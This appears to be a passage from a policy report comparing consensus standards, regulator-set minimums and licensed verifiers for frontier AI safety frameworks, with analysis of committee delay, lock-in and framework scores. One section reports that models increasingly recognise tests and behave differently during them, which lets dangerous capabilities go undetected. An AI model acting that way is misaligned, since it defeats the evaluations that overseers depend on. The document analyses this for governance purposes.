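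Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, used this change to measure how commercial interests affect how long committees take to agree. His data covered drafts submitted between 1993 and 2003, including 2,601 revised at least once, from 249 committees. For each committee, he calculated the share of organisations on its email list with commercial addresses, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

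A simple comparison of more and less commercial committees would have been misleading, since the commercial ones may also have had harder technical problems. Simcoe therefore also looked at the ideas and advice that the IETF publishes without endorsing them as standards. These documents go through the same process, often in the same committees, but companies have much less reason to fight over them. If commercial committees were slow only because their technology was difficult, both types of document should have been delayed.

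On average, standards took 774 days and unendorsed documents took 595. Each additional percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to a standard, relative to the unendorsed documents. Commercial participation in the committees grew by about 30 points over the period, which amounts to roughly eight extra months per standard. Other versions of the analysis gave between 4.2 and 12.3 days per point, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

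In the main analysis, the gap between standards and unendorsed documents was about five months wider for proposals by authors from universities and non-profits. Simcoe attributes this to their having less to trade, because a large company can give way on one standard in return for help with another, or license its patents. Outsiders on an AI safety committee would probably have the same disadvantage.

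These results show that commercial stakes slow committees down, but they don't show that the stakes weaken the resulting standards. In Simcoe's model, some delay is useful because the technology improves in the meantime, and conflict can even lead to a better standard. He didn't estimate whether the public gained or lost, and he thought one might reasonably conclude that the IETF had managed a very difficult transition well.

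People who want a standard soon can also cite the IETF. If commercial stakes cause delay, it makes sense to start before they grow. Farrell (1996), in *Choosing the Rules for Formal Standardization*, includes an early start among the ways to reduce delay, and Simcoe points out that the Internet's basic protocols were in place before companies became heavily involved. Frontier AI is already a large business, so the chance to start early has partly passed, but the companies may have even more to lose in five years.

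### Staying with a standard that everyone would like to leave

Updegrove (2006) warned in *Standards Wars* that standardising too soon can lock an industry into an inferior technology, which may do more long-term harm than an open fight between rivals.

Companies that are unsure of one another may stay with a poor standard even though they would all benefit from moving together to a better one. Farrell and Saloner (1985) called this "excess inertia" in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*. They showed that it wouldn't occur if the companies all had the same preferences and knew everything relevant about one another, because each would switch knowing that the others would follow.

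Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers use the test a standard prescribes, which is worth 10 to each. Researchers then devise a better test, which would be worth 14 to each if both adopted it. A developer that switches alone gets only 4, because customers and insurers can't compare its results with anyone else's. Both would like to switch together, but each thinks there is only a 50% chance that the other will follow. Switching first is therefore worth 9 on average, less than the 10 from staying, so both keep the old test. A developer will switch first only if it thinks the chance that the other will follow is above 60%.

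In this case the two developers would solve the problem by talking, since neither gains by misleading the other. A standards committee is a good place for them to talk, and it can also set a date for everyone to switch. Talk is less reliable when one company has built its whole testing programme around the old method and would rather nobody switched. The discussion then turns into another war of attrition, this time over revising the standard.

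How far the trap applies to AI safety depends on what the standard prescribes. A railway with an unusual gauge can't run its trains on anyone else's track, but a developer that invents a better test can run it alongside the old one. A requirement for "at least 10 days of outside testing" wouldn't stop anyone from changing what the testers do. A requirement to use a particular set of 500 questions would be harder to escape, because the developer would have to keep paying for the old test and might not want to pay for a second. Pistillo and others want detailed, shared tests like this so that outsiders can compare companies. The more people value that comparison, the more a company loses by switching to a better test on its own.

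Economists disagree about how common this kind of lock-in is. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011), a survey of the subject, notes that many people cite the QWERTY keyboard as a bad standard that survived. Liebowitz and Margolis disputed the evidence and argued that markets will usually move to the best available technology when the gain exceeds the cost of switching. Farrell and Simcoe thought the disagreement would be difficult to settle, because nobody can randomly assign early leads to technologies and observe the results.

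The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may expose society to serious harm. The argument from lock-in addresses only the risk of acting too early. It is a good reason to keep particular test methods out of a first standard, but a weaker reason to have no standard.

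### When a pass closes the question

A standard could also affect how people inside a company think about a test result. Without a standard, a safety team has to keep arguing about how much testing is enough. Once there is an official answer, someone who wants another two weeks of tests has to explain why the agreed amount isn't enough, while someone who wants to release the model can point to the pass.

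This would matter less if a pass meant that the model was safe. Suppose one in ten new models can give serious help with a biological weapon, and the standard's test detects this ability 70% of the time, with no false alarms. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and the test catches 70 of them. The other 30 pass, along with the 900 harmless ones. About 3% of the models that pass are still dangerous, compared with 10% before the test, so the test is well worth running, but passing it doesn't prove that a model is safe.

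Now suppose that newer models get better at recognising tests and behave differently during them, and the detection rate falls to 30%. Now 7% of the models that pass are dangerous. The test and the certificate have not changed, and nothing in the company's file shows that the risk has more than doubled. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

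Some of the frameworks already treat tests as better evidence than they are. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five of them for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of very powerful AI. They point out that a test gives a lower limit on what a model can do, because later users may find ways to get more out of it. The frameworks tend to treat the result as the actual level. The reviewers show this by adding the missing words to the companies' sentences. For example, Google DeepMind describes measures for models that "pose risks of severe harm", but they think it should say models that it assesses to pose such risks.

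xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contains a similar gap. It calls safeguards adequate "only if" the model scores within stated limits on certain tests. Read strictly, this makes a good score necessary without making it sufficient, and so commits xAI to very little. A busy reader could easily take it to mean that a good score is enough, and an audited standard with the same wording would make that reading more tempting.

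The reply is that many companies do too little testing for a standard to make them complacent. A 10-day requirement would force a developer that does no outside testing to start. For companies that already test, a carefully drafted standard could guard against complacency by requiring them to estimate how often their test would miss the capability, and to repeat the test when somebody finds a better way of drawing out what a model can do. The risk of complacency is greatest at the companies that now do the most, and certified companies in other industries offer better evidence about it than reasoning alone.

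### Whether the frameworks deserve to be copied

Collman and his co-authors object, more basically, that the frameworks rest on confidence that nobody has justified. They speak for themselves rather than for MIRI as a whole, and they reviewed documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI dated between December 2023 and March 2025. Several of the companies have since revised theirs.

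They compare frontier AI development to walking through a minefield. A sensible plan would avoid the mines people can detect, improve the detectors, and allow for mines nobody can detect yet. They found that most frameworks attempt the first of these, some mention the second, and hardly any deal with the third. The companies list the routes to catastrophe they can foresee, choose warning signs for each, and promise to act when a sign appears. Any danger that isn't on the list is ignored, as if it were too small to matter.

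Google DeepMind, for instance, looks for the minimal set of capabilities that a model would need to cause a particular harm. Collman and his co-authors doubt that there is always a single such set. A model might help someone engineer a pathogen because it has extensive practical knowledge of biology, because it can learn any skill quickly, or because it is very good at planning and delegating. A company that watches only for the first could miss a model that is dangerous for either of the other reasons. The same objection applies to Pistillo's proposed list of precursory capabilities, however carefully experts compile it.

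In other cases, developers had noticed a gap and left it. Anthropic wrote that it didn't yet understand highly persuasive AI well enough to include it in its commitments, but promised a compelling case that no threat outside its evaluations posed substantial risk. It had also dropped an earlier promise to plan its finances so that it could afford to pause. OpenAI's 2023 framework let the company keep developing models that it still rated "high" risk after safeguards. Collman and his co-authors thought that framework worked as a ceiling, in effect a statement that "This is the most cautious you can expect us to be."

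They want each developer to publish an estimate of the total risk it is creating, including risk from causes it hasn't thought of. Each would also publish how reliable its safeguards are, how likely its tests are to miss something, and how much remaining risk it will accept. These numbers could be rough. They give the example of a company that estimates a 5% chance of catastrophe from causes it hadn't anticipated. They argue that such figures are useful even if critics call them guesses, because 20% and 0.2% have very different practical implications, and they point out that NASA publishes estimates of this kind.

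They don't discuss consensus standards, and a defender of the INCITS project could answer that a standard is a good way to get what they ask for. "The developer shall publish an estimate of total risk" is an ordinary process requirement, and a committee can write it without knowing the right number. Getting it adopted is the difficult part. None of the five frameworks set out a process for producing probabilities, so in the voting example all five developers would be at zero. A committee made up only of developers would reject the requirement. The ten outsiders on the larger committee could pass it with exactly two-thirds of the votes, but every developer would be against it, and the chair could hardly call that consensus. A committee that works from existing practice is unlikely to require something that no developer already does.

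Collman and his co-authors think frontier research is very likely to cause an extinction-level disaster, and they don't expect engineers to find adequate safeguards against a misaligned superintelligence. If they are right, certifying current practice would mostly give false comfort. But their criticisms of the frameworks don't depend on that view, since someone who thinks the danger is far lower could still want to know how often the tests fail.

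In practice, the sceptics' alternative may be no common rule at all. If a committee waits until developers can measure total risk, it may wait many years, and the company with no outside testing will go on as before. This objection is less persuasive than it was in 2023, because three American states and the European Union now have statutes on the most capable models, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. But a developer's legal duties still vary from place to place, and a law that requires companies to publish a framework does not set how good it must be.

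### Standardising only what has settled

Roberts and Ziosi take a position between writing the standard now and waiting. They argue that traditional standards bodies should handle "trailing-edge" problems, which people understand fairly well, and leave "leading-edge" problems at the frontier to more agile organisations such as industry consortia and AI safety institutes. They don't oppose standards, as Ziosi's contribution to *Safety Frameworks and Standards* shows.

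Their reasons come from the interviews, which used fairness in language models as a test case. An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. Faster procedures, including one that lets an outside organisation write a specification and submit it for approval, are still slow compared with AI development, and they give committees less chance to catch a text that mainly suits the companies that wrote it. Researchers know a good deal about removing bias from a program that sorts job applications into two piles, but much less about removing it from a model that writes free text for millions of different purposes, so there is no consensus for a committee to record.

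Fairness is in some ways an unusually hard case, and Roberts and Ziosi don't claim it represents every issue. One interviewee pointed out that a standard built on an American rule of thumb for equal treatment would be illegal to apply in Britain. Countries are less likely to disagree about whether a model has helped a novice make a pathogen. But they may disagree just as much about how much of that risk to accept, which is what capability thresholds are supposed to define.

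On their reasoning, a first frontier standard could reasonably set out who in the company is responsible for risk, what the company must write down before it tests a model, and when it must test again. The standard would leave out thresholds and test methods, but it could refer to separate technical specifications for those, which another body would keep up to date. In the example of outside testing, the standard would require "the period given in the current specification", and the specification would set that period at 10 days. If 10 days proved too short, the other body could raise it to 20 without reopening the standard.

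This would remove much of the risk of lock-in, but it would also make the other body very powerful. Roberts and Ziosi note that the newer organisations tend to work more closely with the advanced AI companies than the traditional bodies do. They don't have to follow ANSI's rules on balance and appeal unless they seek accreditation. If a body can raise the figure from 10 days to 20 in a month, it can also lower it to 5 just as quickly, and fewer outsiders would be able to object.

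## The case for a minimum that a public authority sets and raises

Some people agree with the sceptics that companies shouldn't write the minimum they have to meet, but don't want to wait until researchers can measure risk properly before requiring anything of lagging developers. They want a public authority to study what developers do, write the minimum itself, and keep raising it.

Supporters of a public minimum argue in part that the American government already intervenes without written rules. In April 2026 Anthropic said its Mythos model was too dangerous to release publicly. According to a CNN report carried by KQ2, the Commerce Department then used an export ban to make the company withdraw both Mythos and its public version, Fable, over worries that users could get around the safeguards. ARI complains that the administration regularly prevents releases based on criteria it has not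 specified.

### A floor revised on a fixed cycle

ARI's August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, sets out this position in detail. It covers the few developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or started training, a model using at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps).

Each developer would publish a framework covering five risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and models that escape control. For each risk, the framework must explain how the developer tests for it, why those tests are enough, which results trigger a response, and when the developer will tell the authorities. It must also state the conditions for stopping development or deployment.

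Because state laws don't guarantee that a published framework is any good, ARI adds a regulator that works in a cycle:

1. Developers file their frameworks, and the regulator publishes them all in a catalogue.
2. The regulator collects evidence from the developers' commitments and research, from independent safety researchers, from inspections, and from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models.
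3. It writes minimum standards that every framework must meet.
4. Examiners check the developers against those standards, and their findings feed into the next round.

For the three developers that allow 30, 10 and 0 days of outside testing, the regulator might start with a minimum of 10 days and later move to 20, because the careful developer has shown that longer testing is practical. It could even require 40 days, which nobody has tried. In ARI's words, proven feasibility "informs the floor but does not cap it". A consensus committee, by contrast, would struggle to go beyond existing practice.

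Raising the floor from 10 days to 20 requires no change from a company that already allows 30, while its rivals have to catch up. The company loses only the freedom to drop below 20 later. A careful developer therefore has less reason to hold back from showing what it can do, even if that leads to stricter rules. Until the floor rises, though, the company can still cut its 30 days to 10, despite ARI's claim that the floor prevents backsliding.

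ARI would let private firms help check whether a developer follows its own framework, once enough competent firms exist. Even then, only the government would judge whether the framework is adequate, so a developer could not pass simply by sticking to a reckless threshold.

Because dangers may also appear between reviews, developers would report every quarter on how much of their AI research they have automated, including how much computing power goes to autonomous work and how much of the output a person examines. They would report any major change within four business days. In an emergency, senior officials could halt a model's development or use immediately. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

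The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. ARI leaves the length of the review cycle open, but with a two-year cycle the regulator could revise its first minimum only four times before the law expired. Congress could also remove the floor by letting the law expire, even if the law forbids the regulator to lower it.

### Leaving the detail to licensed verifiers

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, would keep technical standards out of the law. He expects today's criteria to become misleading, and thinks the model may one day be the wrong thing to regulate because customers increasingly adapt models after release. He supports the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, under which the government would license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to judge whether the largest developers' frameworks are adequate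 to control catastrophic risk.

Each of these developers would choose its own verifier, which would report every six months to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time. King hopes the market will attract former AI engineers, insurance specialists and staff from safety institutes. He traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which the government sets objectives and licensed private regulators compete to achieve them.

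Fathom, a non-profit that developed and promotes this model, argues that it does not lock in any one testing method. Verifiers can improve their methods, and the government can revoke the licences of those that do poor work. Fathom also wants the government to be able to make companies close known gaps without waiting until a catastrophe is imminent.

This is a good answer to lock-in, but it leaves the minimum rather vague. The public standard is "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", and two competent verifiers could disagree about whether 10 days of outside testing is adequate. A verifier that has to defend its verdict would probably look for a published standard to cite. The INCITS text could then become the minimum in practice, even though no official had adopted it.

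### Giving the government power to block a model

In June, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed that an agency should be able to stop dangerous models. Developers would test their own models and publish a risk report at least every six months. They would also hire an independent evaluator with access to their best models and the unredacted report. The evaluator would say in a published review whether it disagreed with the developer about the level of risk.

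The agency could act if:

- the developer had not published the required documents or obtained the evaluation;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access; or
- the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The authority could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic treats this as one possible design, and *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its summary of the proposal, suggests that governments could begin with a lighter approach.

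Anthropic would ideally like a government agency to be able to do the evaluator's job, and says that public testing could eventually replace private testing. But it also offers an optional limit it calls "cabined discretion", under which the agency could act only on the listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. Suppose government biologists thought a model would help a novice make a pathogen, but a qualified evaluator with full access thought it would not. The agency would have no grounds to block the model under this limit, whereas under ARI's plan the government's view of the developer's safeguards would prevail.

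| | ARI | King and Fathom | Anthropic, June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides what is adequate | The regulator, in published minimum standards | A licensed verifier, under a general standard | The developer and an evaluator give separate assessments, which an agency reviews |
| Who chooses the outside examiner | At first there is only the government; later the developer picks one and the government another | The developer | The developer, with random assignment as an option |
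| When the government can halt a model | In an emergency, with court approval after 72 hours | When a catastrophe is imminent | After a listed violation, possibly only through a court |

The draft bill that Anthropic took to lawmakers in October seems narrower than the June proposals. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), which relies on Politico's reporting, the government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of human control. The June text required "significant" risk but not imminent risk, although Anthropic says the bill represents the June proposals. A model that gradually made biological weapons easier to build might therefore fail the June test but pass the October one.

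### Finding and keeping the experts

All of these plans need officials who understand frontier models, and the American office that employs such officials is struggling. CAISI, which the government has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). CNN reported in August that it had about 30 staff, a third of the British number.

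Its changes of leadership show how hard it is to find a director who is both expert and acceptable. In April the Commerce Department dropped a researcher who had recently worked at Anthropic and instead appointed Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal AI Safety Org* (2026). Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reports that Fall resigned three months later.

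More money would help CAISI, but only to a point. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined OpenAI's June proposal for a federal law requiring CAISI to test the most capable models before release. She thought that even at $100 million a year, the main difficulty would be paying experts whom industry also wants. Faster hiring rules would not close the pay gap. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds that a bigger budget might not give CAISI authority, because no statute sets out its current duties.

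On the other hand, Khan argues that governments usually turn to private assessors when they have too many assessments to do themselves, which is hardly the problem with only about five frontier developers. Government testing might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent. The British institute shows that a state can build a respected testing team of perhaps 90 people. But the institute cannot require access to models, and Anthropic declined to submit its latest one in September, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

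The law also has to specify what happens when the agency falls behind. OpenAI's proposal would let a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline, so the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests a limited extension instead. ARI would go further and halt development or deployment while anyone disputed whether a safeguard was adequate. That protects the public when the regulator is overworked, but it also makes staff shortages very expensive for developers, who would have good reason to lobby against the whole arrangement.

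### Who influences the regulator

Companies can always try to persuade a regulator that can update its own rules, and they know the most about the subject. Khan thinks they would have the most influence through measurement. If developers help design the test for a dangerous capability and supply the data, they largely decide what counts as dangerous, even if an official signs the document. She would let companies contribute but have the agency publish its methods, get independent experts to validate them, and keep the final say over the text.

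ARI similarly argues that developers should have "input" but not "authorship". The regulator it proposes would also draw on inspections and outside research, which should make it harder for companies to claim that something is impossible. But the agency would have to recruit many of its staff from those same companies, and some would expect to go back. ARI would restrict such moves for examiners. Strict limits would reduce the conflict of interest but make recruitment harder.

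A US agency making binding rules normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons for its decision. Outsiders can take part in this process more cheaply than in a standards committee. A small charity that can't send someone to meetings for 18 months can still write a comment and, in some cases, challenge the rule in court. These steps also slow each increase in the minimum.

Public control doesn't guarantee this openness. TMD's *The new secret White House AI rulebook* reports that the White House's current testing framework is unpublished and that only the participating companies know its details. Politicians can also pressure the experts. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House, and critics told the Associated Press they feared the office's findings could be altered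 or muted. A statute requiring public standards and reasons would make both kinds of influence easier to see but wouldn't remove either.

### What the regulator may not lower

A no-backsliding rule risks locking in outdated requirements. If the regulator could never remove a requirement, developers would have to keep asking a set of 500 questions included in the minimum even after newer models had learned to recognise them.

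ARI tries to avoid this by letting technical requirements loosen as safety research improves, as long as the public's safety margin is no lower than in the previous cycle. For example, a better test could cut outside testing from 10 days to one if it caught at least as many dangerous models.

It is hard to prove that a safety measure is useless. Suppose developers have used the 500 questions on 40 models, and the questions have never revealed a danger that the other tests missed. At the usual 95% confidence level, they could still reveal one in as many as 7% of future models. A cautious official would probably keep them, and with so few frontier models, better evidence would take years to collect. Quite a few useless measures may therefore remain, even though the margin rule permits their removal.

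The rule could also require more than its supporters expect. In the earlier example of a test that catches 70% of dangerous models, about 3% of the models that passed were dangerous. If the share of new models that are dangerous doubles from one in ten to one in five, that figure rises to about 7%. Keeping the public's risk at 3% would take a test that catches 87%. If no such test exists, the regulator must find other safeguards, hold models back, or accept a lower margin.

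ARI doesn't define "safety margin", so the regulator might treat the 70% detection rate, which hasn't changed, as the margin. That reading would let the public's risk more than double without breaking the rule. A law that used the phrase would need to specify which number must not fall, and Khan finds that for several of the risks there is no agreed way to measure it.

Some parts of ARI's plan are more rigid. The regulator could add new kinds of risk but couldn't remove the five in the statute. If manipulation by AI turned out to be a minor problem, developers would still have to test for it until Congress changed the law or let it expire.

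### Verifiers that need clients

King expects competition to improve verifiers, since no developer wants one with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive. But a developer may choose a quick, cheap verifier that asks few questions. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping", and suggests rating evaluators and assigning the good ones at random. Its draft bill would let developers pay evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This would rule out a bonus for a favourable report, but an evaluator could still expect to lose the next contract after a harsh one.

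The threat of losing a licence pushes the other way, and its strength depends on how many clients the verifier has. Suppose a strict report gives a client a 50% chance of leaving. A lenient report brings some chance, p, that the government discovers it and revokes the licence, which costs the verifier all its clients. If it has N clients of equal value, strictness pays when

p × N > 0.5

The government would have to catch more than half of all lenient reports if a verifier had one client, but only more than a tenth if it had five. This is a good reason for ARI's proposed cap on how much of a verifier's income can come from one developer. But if five verifiers compete for five developers, each will have one client on average. ARI's plan to accredit verifiers separately for each kind of risk would help, because a specialist in biological risk could work for all five developers. However, each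 field would then have room for very few specialists, leaving little of the competition that King wants.

ARI also proposes passing the fees through a fund run by the regulator and requiring developers to change verifiers periodically. In the proposal's final phase, a developer would choose one verifier for each risk and the government would assign another, with a review if their findings differed markedly. These rules would make a verifier less likely to lose a contract for writing a harsh report.

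Lenient reports are harder to catch when the risk is a catastrophe than when it is an ordinary failure. Fathom wants the government to revoke a verifier's licence when its work "does not hold up in the field". But if a badly checked developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there is about a 90% chance that nothing will happen in ten years, and its verifier will look as good as a strict one.

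The government would therefore have to repeat some of the work. If it re-examined a quarter of the reports and recognised half of the lenient ones among them, p would be 12.5%, enough to discipline a verifier with five clients but far too little for one with a single client. Partly for this reason, ARI would have government staff permanently carry out a share of the examinations. King also wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI, though he would leave licensing and enforcement to other officials. Those officials would still need someone who could tell a lenient report from a sound one.

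## How settled the practices are that would be written down

A committee or regulator writing a minimum standard will start from the frameworks that developers have already published. A first standard can copy good practice only where someone already follows it, and it will soon be outdated if that practice is still changing.

### What twelve frameworks promise

The most detailed comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and five colleagues at SaferAI. They set 65 criteria for a good framework under four headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. Each heading counts for a quarter of the total, and more important criteria carry more weight within their heading. They scored all twelve frameworks on every criterion and published their reasons.

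A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 25% for a sparse treatment, 50% for a decent one with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm wording such as "we will" earns more than discretionary wording such as "we may consider". One criterion is a measurable limit on how often safeguards may fail, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%, and no framework scored above 10% on it. A committee that wanted to limit a model to complying with at most one in a thousand dangerous requests, as in the earlier example, would have no existing text to copy.

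Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also combined the highest scores that any framework reached on each criterion, which gave 54%.

| | Lowest framework | Median | Highest framework | Best score on each criterion, combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Governance | 7% | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 5% | 21% | 41% | 54% |
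| Identifying risks | 7% | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 5% | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Overall | 8% | 18% | 34% | 54% |

Governance has by far the widest gap between the median and the combined best. G42 has a management committee for AI risk and promises yearly outside audits. OpenAI has an internal advisory group that reviews test results, and Anthropic lets staff report breaches anonymously. Each of these scored 90%, but few other companies have copied them. Banks and nuclear operators have long used similar arrangements, so the researchers suspect that AI companies could adopt them but haven't. In risk analysis, the combined best is only 39%, and the methods may not exist yet.

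The scores warrant some caution. The criteria come from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the study. The study discloses that SaferAI also helped G42, which came third, write its framework. Other graders reach different rankings. AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind.

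The scores also measure what companies have written rather than what they do. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released its Grok 4 model without the document that would normally contain them. A company with careful private procedures and a vague policy would score badly. A framework also gets credit for having a threshold, even a reckless one.

### Three ways to draft from the same material

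A committee could write down what every developer already does, what the median developer does, or the best practice it can find anywhere. The scores, which currently average 19%, give a rough idea of how far apart these three standards would be.

| What the committee writes down | Score of the standard | Developers that must improve | Average if the better developers keep their practice | Average if they drop to the minimum |
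| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What every developer already does | 6% at most | 0 | 19% | 6% |
| What the median developer does | 18% | 5 | 21.5% | 18% |
| The best found anywhere | 54% | 12 | 54% | 54% |

The 6% is the average of the lowest scores under the four headings. The content that all twelve frameworks share must score at most that, because the weakest framework overall isn't the weakest on everything. Cohere, for example, came last in total but scored highest for explaining which risks it prioritizes.

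A standard at the median would raise the scores of the five weakest developers a lot, and Cohere's would more than double. But the average would fall slightly if the leaders cut back to match, as in the example about days of outside testing. A standard at 54% would leave no developer room to cut back, since even Anthropic would have to gain 20 points to meet it.

These sums treat the total as a single scale, but a real standard would consist of separate requirements, and the best ones might not fit together. For example, Naver gives its board or risk committee the final decision on a model, while Anthropic's 2025 policy gave it to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, so a standards committee would have to choose between them. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score comes from a company other than the five that Stelling and colleagues count as leading in capability. Some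 of these other companies may promise more because, with their models, they are less likely to have to keep the promise.

People who want a standard soon can point out that every part of the 54% comes from a policy some company has already published, which makes it hard to call the requirements impractical. Sceptics can reply that a committee of developers will approve something much closer to 6% or 18%, and that 54% is only about half of what SaferAI would expect from a high-risk industry. Supporters of a public minimum can also cite the study, because a regulator could adopt the best practice found anywhere without asking the other eleven companies to agree.

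None of this reveals how a committee would vote, but the scores do suggest where a good vote would matter most. If the committee adopted the best governance practices and stayed at the median for everything else, the standard would score about 32%:

(75 + 16 + 17 + 21) / 4 = 32.25

Only Anthropic and OpenAI now score higher than that. The committee could reach that score without settling any scientific questions about dangerous capabilities. Safety might improve less than the score, though, since a company with an excellent risk committee can still choose a bad threshold.

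### What nearly all the frameworks share

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers the same twelve companies but counts only whether a framework contains something. Of nine elements, three appear in all twelve: safeguards on released models, some form of accountability, and a provision for updating the policy. Security for model weights appears in eleven. Then the agreement weakens:

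- Nine have capability thresholds, nine say when they would halt a release, and nine say how often they will test.
- Eight say when they would halt development.
- Seven promise to test in a way that draws out everything the model can do.

The elements that all the frameworks share are rather easy to satisfy. All twelve mention safeguards for released models, but none scored above 40% on them in SaferAI's study. All twelve have some kind of accountability, but eight scored zero on whether an executive is in charge of risk. By METR's count, Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have no capability thresholds, which most people consider the core of a framework.

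Where thresholds exist, companies sometimes agree more than their different wording suggests. In the excerpts on biological weapons that METR collected, Anthropic's lower threshold concerns people with something like an undergraduate science degree, OpenAI's concerns a novice with a basic technical background, and G42's concerns a person who has studied introductory biology. All three cover a model that would let such a person make a weapon. A committee could probably agree within a few meetings on how to describe that danger.

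A consensus standard would have to choose a baseline for measuring how much a model helps. OpenAI compares that help against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. A model could pass or fail the same trial, with the same novices, depending on the baseline.

### Which parts are ready

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) goes through the stages of risk management and sorts the unsolved problems into three classes: those that lack a scientific or technical consensus, those that arise because AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but organisations do it badly. The examples below apply these classes to the parts of the company frameworks.

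There is no scientific consensus behind these practices. Nobody knows how to show that a capable model won't escape its developer's control. The median score for safeguards against this was 6%, and companies mostly described research they hoped to do. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic concedes that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. In February it had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling out this capability was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. A committee could require developers to publish their argument that a model is safe, but it has no good basis for prescribing the test.

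Some frameworks conflict with established risk management. The safety guidance from ISO and IEC defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. Several frameworks instead use marginal risk, which can fall when a rival releases a dangerous model, even though the developer's own model is as likely to hurt someone as before. The committee will have to choose between the two approaches, because they measure different things and more data won't resolve the conflict.

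Some established practices are poorly implemented. Other industries have used internal audit for decades, but seven of the twelve companies scored zero on it. A committee could require it now, along with a named executive responsible for risk and a route for staff to report breaches. A new company could comply within months, at some cost.

This sorting supports the narrow first standard that follows from Roberts and Ziosi's reasoning, one without thresholds or test methods. The support isn't independent, since Marta Ziosi co-wrote both papers and two of SaferAI's graders also worked on the list of open problems. The list leaves out most of governance to keep the subject manageable, so the case for codifying governance rests mainly on SaferAI's scores. Ziosi and colleagues also warn against treating an area with few listed problems as mature, because researchers may not have explored it enough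 to find them.

### How the frameworks have changed since 2023

Anthropic's revisions to its safety policy suggest that practice is not yet settling. The company published four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, then five more between February and July 2026. Most of the recent ones are minor, but the February version was a complete rewrite.

The table lists the main changes three companies have made to their safety frameworks, starting from the first versions, and whether each change made the framework tighter or looser. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first versions in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its first in 2024.

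| Version | Change | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Tests at least every six months instead of every three | Looser |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for models that could help a state's weapons programme | Tighter |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | More kinds of insider fall outside what its security must withstand | Looser |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | No more promise to pause whatever other developers do | Looser |
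| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Published risk reports and safety goals | Tighter |
| Anthropic 3.2, April 2026 | An oversight trust outside the board can request external reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tighter |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | No more dedicated work on finding new categories of risk | Looser |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Safeguards may change if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | Looser |
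| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | Harmful manipulation joins the list of risks | Tighter |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | "Substantially accelerating" replaces a benchmark of doubling the speed of AI research | Looser |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | Release decisions may take account of risk relative to competitors | Looser |

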